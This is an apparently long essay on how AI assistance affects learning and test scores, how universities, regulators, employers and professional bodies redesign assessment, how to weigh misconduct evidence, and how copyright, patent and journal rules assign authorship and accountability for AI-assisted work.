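Pupils who had GPT Base scored 17% lower on the exam than the comparison group, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor did no detectable harm, but pupils who had it learned no more than those with books, despite scoring more than twice as high during practice. Pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

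Copying is the likely explanation. Pupils with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, and the answer it gave was right only about half the time. GPT Base's reasoning errors lowered pupils' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their scores on the matching exam problems, as one would expect if they had copied the answers without learning the method.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The group with the assistant wasn't significantly faster at the tasks, and it scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably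 because the group without it had run into more errors and had to fix them.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users by how they had worked with it:

| Manner of use | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
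| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Judged only by their finished programs, the group in the bottom row would look much like the group in the top row. But the groups are tiny and people chose their own way of working, so the scores may partly reflect who was curious enough to ask questions.

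*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger set of three experiments on fractions and reading, with 1,222 participants in total. Some participants worked with GPT-5, preloaded with the correct answers, then lost it without warning for the last three problems. In the best-controlled experiment on fractions, people who lost the AI solved 71% of those problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had it, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. These two groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, but they too had chosen how to use the AI rather than being assigned.

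The difference between 0.2 and 0.74 standard deviations isn't surprising. Most adults have seen fractions before, whereas Shen and Tamkin's participants were new to Trio. Small studies also tend to produce more extreme results. Liu and colleagues paid people the same regardless of how many problems they solved, so some of the loss may be reduced effort rather than reduced ability. In the reading experiment, people who had lost access to the AI skipped 8% of the final questions, compared with 1% in the other group.

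All three trials tested people within the same session, so they don't show how long the losses last. Longer-term evidence is harder to interpret because a gap between homework and exam marks can have several causes. Rogelberg (2026), in *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*, reports on research with more than 26,000 Chinese high school students. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) found such a gap among students who could use AI for assignments, but notes that assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing.

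Researchers also have to verify that people taking an unaided test don't use AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings. Otherwise, they would have compared two groups that both included AI users, and could have concluded that the assistant made no difference.

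### Why aided scores bunch together

As AI systems improve, a result produced with AI help may depend very little on the person. In a small trial reported in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), five people with master's degrees in data science tried to reproduce results from 20 research papers by rerunning the papers' code. Each person attempted five papers with a coding agent and five without, with a limit of three hours per paper. They took 2.11 times as long without the agent, and the true ratio is probably higher because five of the 25 unaided sessions reached the time limit.

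That is a large speedup, although the five participants had also co-written the study and nobody independently checked whether the results were correct. But in 19 of the 25 aided sessions, the agent did everything after the person started it, so a manager who compared the participants' aided times would mostly have been comparing papers and runs of the agent. Nadgir and colleagues add that people who reproduce a paper by hand may understand it better, which the time measurements don't capture.

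Riedl and Weidmann's data show the same bunching with weaker AI. The variance in ability fell from 1.39 when people worked alone to 0.58 when they had the AI. If two people's unaided abilities differ by one unit, the stronger has a 73% chance of answering a question correctly alone when the weaker has a 50% chance. On a question where the weaker has a 50% chance with the AI, the stronger has only about 61% with it. Part of the narrowing occurs because people who already get nearly everything right can't improve much. In the Turkish school, both AI tools also narrowed the spread of practice marks, but the spread of exam marks was no narrower than in classes without AI.

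In the investment firm, the trainee and the senior analyst score 58 points apart when they work alone and 8 points apart when they use the AI. The analyst and the senior analyst score 28 points apart alone and get the same score with the AI. Any panel makes marking errors of a few points, which hardly matter when candidates are 28 points apart but can decide who ranks higher when they are 8 points apart.

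Test designers express this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people:

reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

Suppose candidates' true unaided scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and marking error has a standard deviation of 5. Reliability is 225 / (225 + 25), or 0.9, which is good enough for most decisions. If using the AI reduces the standard deviation of true scores to 3 points and marking error stays the same, reliability falls to 9 / (9 + 25), or about 0.26. The examiner would have to average 25 such tests to get back to 0.9.

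The problem is worst when the AI scores higher alone than with a person, as often happens with novices in trials on dangerous biological tasks. The best strategy is then to submit the AI's answer unchanged, and everyone who does so gets about the same score, whatever they know. A knowledgeable person who overrules the AI may even score lower than someone who submits its answers without reading them.

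### Tasks that restore the differences

Harder questions help only if they are also hard for the AI. Otherwise, the examiner has to test the parts of the work where a person's judgment can still change the result.

**Spotting errors.** Suppose the AI gets 38 of 40 questions right. Someone who accepts every answer scores 38. Someone who catches half of the AI's errors and never rejects a right answer scores 39 on average. Only the two questions the AI got wrong can separate these people, and one time in four the more careful person will miss both errors and score 38 too.

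The examiner could instead present 40 of the AI's answers, half of them wrong, and ask the person to identify the wrong ones. Accepting every answer or rejecting every answer scores 20, while the careful person averages 30. The wrong answers should be real ones from the AI, because invented errors may be easier to spot. People probably check more carefully when they know that half the answers are wrong than they would at work, where errors may be rare. The examiner also needs new items whenever a better model stops making the old mistakes.

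The older advice dataset suggests that such a test would find real differences between people. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people in that dataset varied almost as much in how far they deferred to the AI as in their own judgment. A test on which the AI is nearly always right would reward deference and hide this variation.

To test how well people set goals, an examiner can give each candidate a company's accounts with no thesis and ask for a short instruction to the AI. The same AI then writes every report, a panel scores them, and the examiner subtracts the score the AI gets when it chooses the thesis itself. Mira, whose one-sentence thesis led to a report that scored 90, should do well on this test. The AI's output varies from run to run, so the examiner needs to run each instruction several times and test each candidate on several companies. Scores will bunch together here too if the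 AI learns to choose theses as well as people do.

Mira also picked the best of 16 drafts. An examiner can test how well candidates judge drafts by having experts score a set in advance and asking each candidate to choose one. If the drafts average 70 and the best scores 90, someone choosing at random gets 70 on average and a perfect judge gets 90. That leaves 20 points to separate candidates, even though the AI wrote every word. In the older advice dataset, people gained only 21–38% of what they could have gained by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's, which left this kind of test plenty of room to tell good judges from poor ones.

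## Deciding what a degree, licence or job test should certify

Examiners can measure what people do alone and what they do with an AI, but a body that awards a qualification has to decide which of these it certifies. Few degree certificates specify this. *Verifiable judgment* (Villena, 2026) cites a survey which found that 94% of UK undergraduates now use AI for assessed work, up from 88% a year earlier. A mark for take-home work therefore reflects an unknown mixture of aided and unaided skill.

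### Unaided skill, aided skill or both

The main reason to certify unaided skill is that people who rely on an AI still have to notice when it is wrong and carry on when it is unavailable. For the same reason, aviation authorities require airline pilots to show that they can fly by hand, although the autopilot does most of the flying. Unaided tests also separate candidates better, because aided scores tend to bunch together.

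Doing a task and checking it are different skills. A good programmer may skim an AI's code and miss a fault that a weaker but more suspicious one finds. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, unaided ability only partly predicted aided ability. An awarding body that cares about checking should test it directly, for example by asking candidates to find the errors in a set of real AI answers. Unaided tests would still be needed for skills needed in emergencies and for basic skills that later learning depends on.

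The case for certifying skill with AI is that most graduates will work with it, so an exam without it tests them in conditions they will seldom meet. Villena goes further, arguing that if a machine can produce so much assessed work, the assessments were probably measuring the wrong thing. That doesn't follow for every task. A calculator can do a seven-year-old's sums, but doing them by hand still shows whether the child can add, a skill the child will need to notice a misplaced decimal point. Villena's argument is more convincing for final-year projects, which are meant to resemble paid work.

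When a test allows AI, students who pay for a better one may get better marks, so a fair test has to give everyone the same AI. Marks earned with AI also go out of date, because a score achieved with a 2026 model may be a poor guide to what the same person could do with a 2029 model.

Certifying aided and unaided performance separately would give employers much more information. An employer who saw only the aided scores of the trainee and the senior analyst, which are 8 points apart, might hire the trainee for a job that sometimes has to be done without AI. *AI, assessment and belonging* (2026), from the higher education think tank HEPI, expects universities to offer both kinds of assessment as normal practice. Universities could do this without awarding two degrees, by giving the conditions next to each mark on a transcript. The think tank Policy Exchange wants transcripts to include more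 information about assessment methods, according to The Spectator Australia.

Separate marks cost more to produce, and employers may ignore one of them. The expense is easiest to justify for licences in fields like medicine or engineering, where mistakes can harm strangers. There is also a good case for giving both marks on degrees, because universities don't know where their graduates will work. An employer knows what the job involves and can often test only for that.

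### What universities and regulators have decided

The University of Sydney divides assessments into secure and open ones. Secure assessments are supervised, and teachers decide whether students may use AI in them. Open assessments include most take-home work, and teachers can't forbid AI in them, because a ban that nobody can enforce penalises the students who obey it. University staff developed this "two-lane" approach in 2023. In November 2024 the university announced that it would base its rules on the approach, and it phased them in during 2025.

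*Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes a similar system at the University of Bath, where every assessment must either take place in a closed, AI-free environment or assume that students will use AI. At both universities, marks for open work aren't evidence of unaided skill, so the secure assessments have to cover every unaided skill the degree certifies.

In *Assessment reform for the age of artificial intelligence* (November 2023), Australia's regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), advises universities to combine several kinds of evidence and plan assessment across a whole degree. Its September 2025 follow-up offers three routes: redesign assessment across the programme, secure some assessment in every unit, or mix the two. Securing every unit is simpler to organise, but a three-year degree with 24 units would need at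 least 24 secure assessments. A programme-wide plan might need only eight, but departments used to setting their own exams would have to agree on them.

The Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, studied the problem with Advance HE, a charity that works on university teaching. They consulted more than 300 students and staff between June and September 2026. The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the skills being tested. It also says that universities usually can't prove whether a student followed their AI policy. It recommends secure, AI-free assessments, which it considers often the most effective, but supports assessments that include AI if universities design them carefully.

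Josh Freeman, a manager at the regulator, said during a webinar that many current assessments are "not fit for purpose", according to *Kelly Coate rejects Ofqual return to in-person exams* (Turner, 2026). The article's headline mistakenly names Ofqual, the schools regulator. Freeman's much-quoted phrase is blunter than the report's summary. The research consisted mostly of conversations, so it can't show what share of assessments are unfit.

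*Ban all remote unsupervised tests ‘immediately’, urges report* (Times Higher Education, 2026) gives 2024 figures from Policy Exchange, which approached 120 UK universities. Of these, 78% relied on remote online exams for marks that counted. Only 10% had online supervision for all of these exams, and 70% planned to keep using unsupervised ones.

The regulator did not order universities to adopt any particular method, but it can sanction those that fail to meet its requirements. Possible sanctions include fines and the suspension of funding, according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026).

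Some university leaders objected, including Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, who said that returning to in-person exams as a "whole-institution approach" was the worst thing a university could do. That would be a strong objection to replacing all coursework with exams, but the regulator hadn't proposed this. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, points out that the regulator's report mentions "traditional" approaches only once, in a passage about the University of Melbourne's wider range of secure assessments.

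Cost is a more serious problem. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, accepts that universities are responsible for their standards but notes that most are redesigning teaching without a roadmap or much money.

In England, Ian Bauckham, the head of the qualifications regulator Ofqual, also planned to announce "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework in reformed qualifications, according to *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026). The first of these qualifications, called V Levels, start in 2027.

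### Professional exams and hiring tests

Professional bodies can more freely insist on supervision because they control the exam. ACCA, an international accountancy body, introduced remote exams during the pandemic. In December 2025 it said it would end them from March 2026, except in exceptional cases, because methods of cheating were improving faster than its safeguards. The change makes the exams more secure but less convenient for candidates who live far from a test centre.

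The Solicitors Qualifying Exam is evidence that a profession can set its own test when it doubts that marks from different universities are comparable. It replaced exams run by university law schools, and the solicitors' regulator said it wanted a consistent standard for everyone. Policy Exchange cites it as an example of testing that employers now have to add because they can't rely on degrees. But the exam began in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it can't have been a response to AI.

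Some employers now test how candidates work with AI, while others are returning to in-person interviews. In June 2025 Canva, an Australian design-software company, announced that it expected candidates for many engineering jobs to use AI in technical interviews. Its old questions had become too easy because an AI could answer them almost immediately. It replaced them with longer, deliberately vague tasks, such as building a system to manage take-offs and landings at a busy airport, so candidates have to decide what to build and correct the AI's code. In the same month, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was bringing back at least one in-person interview to check that candidates knew the fundamentals.

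Permitting AI in a test doesn't guarantee that the test will measure how well someone works with AI. In January 2026, Anthropic described a take-home test for engineers who make its software run faster. Candidates could use AI. Claude Opus 4 beat most applicants, and Opus 4.5 matched the best of them within the two-hour limit. A strong applicant's submission was therefore hard to tell from that of someone who had handed the whole task to the model. Anthropic replaced the test with more unusual puzzles, on which its models did worse. Much stronger models have appeared since, so any employer relying on this approach needs to run each new model on the test before candidates do.

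Take-home tests that forbid AI are usually the worst choice, because they reward candidates who break the rule. Employers who want to measure what candidates can do without AI should supervise the test. To measure how well candidates work with AI, they should supply the AI, record the session and compare the results with what the AI produces alone.

### What supervised exams secure and what they miss

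A supervised exam can establish who did the work and make outside help difficult. Universities can run it on locked-down computers, so that students don't have to write by hand, which many now find hard. The exam can also permit AI, if everyone has the same system and the examiners want to measure how well people work with it.

A three-hour exam is too short to test some of the most important things people learn at university. A student can't spend a month finding out that a research question was badly chosen, collect new data, or come back to a draft after a week and see that the argument fails. If only exams count, students also have less reason to practise these things.

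Examiners can supervise parts of a long project. Halfway through, students could spend two hours in a supervised room analysing data they haven't seen before, using the method from their project. Near the end, they could bring their own draft, receive a new criticism of it and revise it on the spot. These sessions test whether students can analyse and revise, but they don't show who chose the question or did the rest of the work.

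AI glasses are the newest threat to supervised exams. A camera in the frame photographs the question, an AI on a paired phone or remote server answers it, and the answer appears in the lens or plays through a small speaker. Times Higher Education's *‘Checkmate’ looms for traditional tests amid AI glasses epidemic* (2026) reports an expert's warning that a case in New Zealand was "the tip of the iceberg" and that banning the glasses won't solve the problem. The warning may prove right, but one case doesn't show how common such cheating is.

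For now, checking glasses at the door seems worthwhile. If 150 of 300 candidates wear glasses and each pair takes 20 seconds to inspect, the checks take 50 minutes of staff time, which five invigilators could finish in ten minutes. Collecting phones would also disable glasses that need a phone to work. Candidates who use smart glasses because of a disability, for example to read captions, would need an approved device or a separate room. Inspection will get harder as the electronics shrink, and universities may eventually need smaller rooms or more face-to-face questioning for their most important exams.

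### From a detector flag to a finding of misconduct

Open assessments avoid many disputes about AI because they allow students to use it. Where a rule still limits its use, a university needs a fair way to handle suspected breaches.

Disciplinary panels at English universities normally use the civil standard of proof, the balance of probabilities, so the university has to show that the student more likely than not broke the rule. In the earlier example with 1,000 essays, 180 of the 251 flagged students had broken the rule, so a flagged student was 72% likely to have done so. A panel that relied on this figure alone could find against all 251, including the 71 who had done nothing wrong.

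Legal theorists discuss a similar puzzle. If 501 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo got in without paying, any given spectator probably didn't pay, but few people think a court should hold that spectator liable on this statistic alone. It doesn't show what that particular person did, and someone who did pay has nothing specific to rebut.

The 72% also depends on a fifth of the students having broken the rule, and a university rarely knows the real proportion. If only 50 of the 1,000 had broken it, with the same amount of permitted polishing, a flagged student would have a 38% chance of being guilty.

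Oral questioning adds evidence about the individual. Suppose all 251 flagged students answer five questions about their essays, and a pass requires four good answers. As in the earlier calculation, 92% of real authors pass, and so do 34% of people who only partly understand the work. If the rule-breakers all fall into the second group, the results are:

| Evidence | Broke the rule | Followed it | Share who broke it |
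|---|---|---|---|
| Flag only | 180 | 71 | 72% |
| Flag, then a pass | 61 | 65 | 48% |
| Flag, then a fail | 119 | 6 | 95% |

Questioning therefore helps most of the innocent students and strengthens the case against most of those who broke the rule. The 95% would be lower if the innocent students who were flagged also tended to do badly when questioned. Second-language students, for example, may use AI to polish their prose and also struggle to answer questions aloud. If only 70% of the innocent flagged students passed, 21 of them would fail, and 85% of all the students who failed would have broken the rule.

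A process log can also add evidence about the individual. For example, it may show that a student pasted in a long passage from a chatbot, which the panel can ask about. Times Higher Education's *To respond to AI* warns that students can have an AI generate the documents meant to show their process, so panels should give more weight to timestamps the student couldn't alter.

How sure the panel should be depends on the harm each mistake would do. Suppose punishing an innocent student is C times as bad as clearing a guilty one, and p is the probability of guilt. Punishment does less expected harm when (1 − p) × C is smaller than p, which means:

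p > C / (1 + C)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, C is 1 and the threshold is 50%, which is the balance of probabilities. If punishing an innocent student is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 90%. Ofqual's *Talking to students about AI in coursework* (2026) warns that pupils who generate coursework with AI and don't disclose it can lose a qualification entirely. A penalty that severe needs much stronger evidence than an order to redo one assignment. A university whose rules fix the standard at the balance of probabilities can still reserve expulsion for cases with much stronger evidence.

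If examiners doubt that an essay shows what the student can do, they can often set a new supervised task and use that mark, without deciding whether the student cheated or recording any misconduct. This follows from Dawson and colleagues' view that validity matters more than intent. However, some honest students will have to sit an extra test, and some cheats will escape punishment. Choosing some unflagged students at random for the same task would reduce the stigma and catch some cases the detector missed. Formal hearings could then focus on cases with specific evidence, such as invented sources, which a student shouldn't submit whether or not an AI made them up.

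### A plan for one master's programme

Suppose a university runs a one-year master's in financial analysis for 100 students. It wants graduates to be able to analyse accounts alone, use an AI without being misled by it, and carry out a long investigation. A programme-wide plan could look like this, with invented but plausible staff times:

| Outcome | Method | Additional staff time |
|---|---|---|
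| Analyse a company's accounts alone | Three-hour supervised exam without AI | 84 hours: 20 to write it, 14 to supervise and 50 to mark |
| Direct an AI and catch its mistakes | Two-hour supervised test with the same AI for everyone | 67 hours: 40 to write it, 10 to supervise and 17 to mark |
| Carry out a long investigation | Open project with a simple process log, then a 30-minute oral exam with two examiners | 133 hours for the oral exam: 33 to prepare and 100 to hold it |
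| Practise and improve | Open weekly exercises with feedback but no marks | None beyond current teaching |

The second test combines two tasks from the previous section, spotting an AI's errors and writing it a short instruction for a company report. This test takes the longest to write because the errors go out of date as models improve. Software can mark the first task, and staff assess whether each instruction sets a sensible goal.

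The oral exam has time for only about six questions, so a borderline result should lead to a second session. Wright and Ji warn that universities risk rewarding students for speaking smoothly, so the rubric should not give marks for it.

The new assessments take 284 hours. If the programme stops marking two take-home essays, at half an hour per essay, it saves 100 hours. That leaves 184 extra hours, or just under two hours per student. At £50 an hour, this costs £9,200, excluding rooms and computers.

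The university also has to decide how to combine the marks. Suppose the project counts for 60% and the unaided exam for 40%. A student who gets 75 for a project that an AI mostly wrote and 25 in the exam averages 55, which is above the usual master's pass mark of 50. Averaging would let the student graduate without the skill the exam was meant to check. The programme should require a pass in each of the two supervised tests and in the oral exam, however good the project is.

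Requiring a separate pass in each part makes a competent student more likely to fail through bad luck. If a competent student has a 95% chance of passing each part and the results are independent, only 86% pass all three the first time. Allowing one resit for each part raises this to 99%. A weak student with a 20% chance on each part would pass all three only about 5% of the time, even with the resits. Real results are not fully independent, so the university should check these figures against its own students' marks.

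The transcript would list the exam as unaided, name the AI and its version next to the second mark, and describe the project as open work that the student defended in person. An employer reading it in 2029 could give less weight to a mark earned with an obsolete AI and still use the unaided exam mark.

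## Deciding who is the author and who answers for errors

A copyright registration, a patent or a journal article has to name people, whereas a transcript can list aided and unaided marks side by side. Copyright offices, patent offices and journals use different tests to decide whom to name, so the same record of joint work can make someone an author under one test but not under another. Passing any of these tests also doesn't settle who should answer for errors in the work.

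### Copyright and control over expression

US copyright protects expression, such as the words of a report or the lines and colours of a picture, but not ideas. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) that prompts alone don't give people enough control over the output of current AI systems to make them its authors. People keep the copyright in their own material if it remains perceptible in the output. They can also qualify by selecting or arranging AI material creatively enough, or by modifying it enough, as quoted in Sookman's *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI* (2025). The Office judges each case on its facts.

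Courts have settled only the case where no one claims that a human contributed. Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in a picture, listing his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as the sole author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in Thaler v. Perlmutter that an author must be human, and on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) points out that Thaler never claimed any human involvement, so the court didn't have to decide how much human involvement authorship requires.

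Allen v. Perlmutter is a dispute over the authorship of an image made with AI. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", which won a digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives one side of the dispute, describes his attempt to register it. Allen said he had entered prompts at least 624 times, chosen one image, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. The Office asked for the prompts, the image as Midjourney had produced it and a description of his edits. Allen described the kinds of prompts he had used but wouldn't disclose their text. The Office offered to register his own edits if he disclaimed the AI image underneath them, but he declined, so it registered nothing.

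Allen argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the result. The Office replies that his prompts were only ideas, and that Midjourney's training data and the random noise it starts from determined most of how the picture looks. The 624 prompts are good evidence of effort but weak evidence of control, because someone who could control the result would need fewer attempts. A wildlife photographer may also take 600 shots to get a good one, but decides where to point the camera. The case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

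The Office relies partly on older cases about commissioned work. In one, a woman told programmers what her company's software should do, and the court held that she wasn't an author of the code. In another, a man gave a printer detailed directions for combining a set of maps, and the court held that he could be the author because the printer only had to follow his directions. Kim's student, who dictated every goal and constraint to an AI, would probably be treated like the woman unless the student also dictated the wording.

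A newer lawsuit may be harder for the Office to win. Ankit Sahni took a photograph of a sunset and had an AI tool render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result, and Sahni sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates notes that it isn't clear what he should disclaim, since he took the photograph and chose the style. Even if Sahni or Allen wins, the Office might only have to examine the facts of each case more closely.

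Editing a text line by line may not be enough to make someone its author either. The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works* reports that a writer named Shupe said she had adjusted "almost every line in some way" in text from ChatGPT. The Copyright Office eventually registered her selection and arrangement of the text, but not the sentences.

These rules would produce an odd result at the investment firm. Mira's thesis was the most valuable contribution to her report, but she may have contributed nothing that copyright protects. A thesis is an idea, and the Office doesn't accept that picking a favourite from AI outputs makes someone the author. Tom took his thesis from the AI but could claim copyright in his rewording, if it was creative enough.

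*What Makes Creation Human?* proposes a test that would probably favour Mira. Authorship depends on whether a person's reasons shaped the work as it developed, and whether the person could reject the AI's direction and change course. Having the first idea or choosing the final version isn't enough. Allen's prompts would be central evidence, because they could show whether he changed his aims in response to what he saw. Under the Office's rule, though, even a complete set of prompts would probably not have made him the author of the Midjourney image.

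### Patents and the moment of conception

For a patent, ideas matter more than wording. The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) says that only people can be inventors and that the usual test of "conception" applies whether or not they used AI. Conception means forming a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention" in one's mind. The idea must be specific enough that someone with ordinary skill could build the invention without extensive research, so a general goal or research plan isn't enough.

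The Patent Office's guidance replaced a February 2024 version that applied a test for joint inventors to people working with AI. The office now uses that test only when several people worked on an invention, since an AI can't be a joint inventor. It treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, that can supply ideas without becoming an inventor.

The guidance doesn't explain how a person can conceive a solution that an AI supplied in full. Suppose a chemist asks an AI for a coating that ice won't stick to, and the AI names a compound that works the first time. The chemist had only a goal before the AI answered. If the chemist had instead tested three of the AI's suggestions, worked out why they failed and specified the change that fixed the problem, they would have a much stronger claim to having conceived the solution.

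The problem may seldom come up during an application, because the Patent Office generally presumes that the named inventors are the real ones. It is more likely to matter later, if a competitor challenges the patent. The guidance says an inventor must be able to describe the invention with particularity, but the chemist could quickly learn to describe the AI's compound. Dated notes and chat logs are better evidence because they can show who first had the specific solution. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) therefore advises companies to document the human contribution.

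### Journals and responsibility for the whole article

Many journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which has said since 2023 that an AI can't be an author because it can't be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. Human authors must disclose their use of AI and take responsibility for the material it produced. To be an author at all, a person has to meet four conditions:

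- make a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to its data or analysis
- draft the article or review it critically
- approve the final version
- agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work

If the firm's reports were research articles, Mira would have a good claim to authorship under these rules, because she supplied the central idea and read the drafts critically. Tom's claim would be weaker, despite his rewording, because the AI supplied the thesis and the outline.

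The fourth condition requires authors to agree to make sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the work's accuracy or integrity. This is easily misread as accepting blame for every mistake. A statistician can honestly make this promise about a colleague's laboratory work, but it is harder to see how anyone can make it about an AI's argument that no author understands. The contribution statements proposed for mathematics would at least expose that problem by recording who checked the reasoning.

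| Rule | What the person must have supplied | Useful evidence | What counts for little |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright | Creative expression that survives in the work | The raw AI output, the final version and the person's own source material | The number of prompts, effort, ideas |
| US patents | A specific and complete solution | Dated notes and chats that show when the solution became specific | A general goal, or who wrote the description |
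| Medical journals | A substantial intellectual contribution, critical work on the text, approval and accountability | A contribution statement, an AI disclosure and each author's agreement | The share of words the person typed |

An organisation that saves only the final text and a percentage of human words will have poor evidence for all three.

### Judgments that nobody owns

Ye argues that a trace of who contributed what can inform a decision about accountability but can't settle it. A log may show that the AI proposed a claim and that a person accepted it two minutes later. The duties that came with the job determine whether the person was entitled to rely on the AI and who has to put things right if the claim is false.

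Ye is most concerned about "unowned judgment", which is an evaluation, claim or decision that an AI shaped and that no accountable person or institution is ready to stand behind. A peer reviewer can come to own an AI's criticism of a paper by assessing the criticism independently and being able to defend it. Tom could do the same with his thesis.

Ye recommends "judgment ownership checkpoints". An institution picks the most important decisions and, for each one, names a person who must be able to explain it, endorse it, answer challenges and take responsibility for correcting it. For the firm, these might be whether to claim that sales are overstated, which figures to use as support and whether to publish. This is much less work than reviewing every prompt. But people could easily start signing off without reading, so the firm should sometimes question the named person about the decision.

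*Nobody Did This* (Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop exercise on the same problem. Participants get a report, its drafts and a complete log of the team's interactions with AI agents. They have to work out who had the central idea, whose position won a disagreement, which contributions survived the AI's rewriting and who should be accountable if the main claim is wrong. The organisers expected that the log would not be enough to answer these questions definitively.

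They planned the materials themselves, so the exercise illustrates their argument more than it tests it. A log can settle some questions about who wrote what first, but accountability is a question of what ought to happen. Imteyaz and colleagues also suggest that some of the evidence people look for never existed, because an idea formed gradually in conversation and nobody noticed whose it was. Better logging wouldn't help in those cases.

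### Holding the signer responsible for everything

A simpler rule is that whoever signs the work answers for all of it. A client who loses money then doesn't have to reconstruct an analyst's conversation with a chatbot. The signer has a reason to check the work, and can refuse to sign. An AI can't pay damages or lose a professional licence, so any responsibility assigned to it would in practice fall on nobody, or on a supplier that may have excluded liability in its contract.

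Courts already apply a version of this rule to lawyers. In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca, and ChatGPT invented court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in the federal court hearing the case, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without checking the decisions it cited. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

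LoDuca hadn't used ChatGPT, so a measure of contribution would have given him almost no part in the error. The fine was still reasonable, because he could have looked up the cases before signing. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance. It also counted against the lawyers that they stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers reported that they couldn't find them.

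Clients can impose a penalty too. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that cited nonexistent works. The corrected version disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model. The government could ask for a refund without knowing which consultant had accepted which sentence.

These cases differ from sanctions for using AI at all. In 2026 the machine learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to identify reviewers who appeared to have broken a ban on AI, and Ye reports that it rejected hundreds of submissions as a result. A reviewer could have been caught this way even if every criticism in the review was correct.

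The main objection to the signer rule is that people can be blamed for errors they had no real control over. Suppose a company gives one employee hundreds of AI recommendations to approve each day, with no access to the data behind them. If the employee answers for every error, the company can shift the blame to them and has little reason to improve the system. Ye warns about this "moral crumple zone."

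I think both sides are right, but about different relationships. The client should be able to recover the full loss from the firm, whatever happened inside it. Before passing all the blame to the person who signed, the firm should ask whether that person had the time, information and authority to catch the error. LoDuca had all three, but the employee with hundreds of approvals a day probably didn't.

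### Measuring how much a reviewer changes

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a formal measure of human influence. They distinguish role responsibility, the duties someone is accountable for, from causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on outcomes. Their main example is a weapon system that identifies targets but leaves the final decision to an operator. For a system of that kind, the measure is:

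responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here Y is the machine's recommendation and X is the person's decision. H is entropy, the average surprisal of an outcome. H(X) is the uncertainty about the person's decision before anyone knows the recommendation, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The score is 0 if the recommendation completely predicts the decision and 1 if it doesn't help predict the decision at all.

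Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 50 "yes" and 50 "no", and a reviewer reverses one of each. The final decisions are still split 50–50, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once someone knows the recommendation, there is a 98% chance that the decision will match it:

H(X|Y) = −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02 ≈ 0.14 bits

The reviewer therefore scores about 0.14, or about 0.12 if both reversals turned a "yes" into a "no". Both scores are well above 0.02, the share of decisions the reviewer changed, because each rare reversal is very surprising.

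Other rates of reversal show what the measure leaves out:

| Recommendations reversed, half in each direction | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0 |
| 2 of 100 | 0.14 |
| 10 of 100 | 0.47 |
| 50 of 100 | 1 |
| 100 of 100 | 0 |

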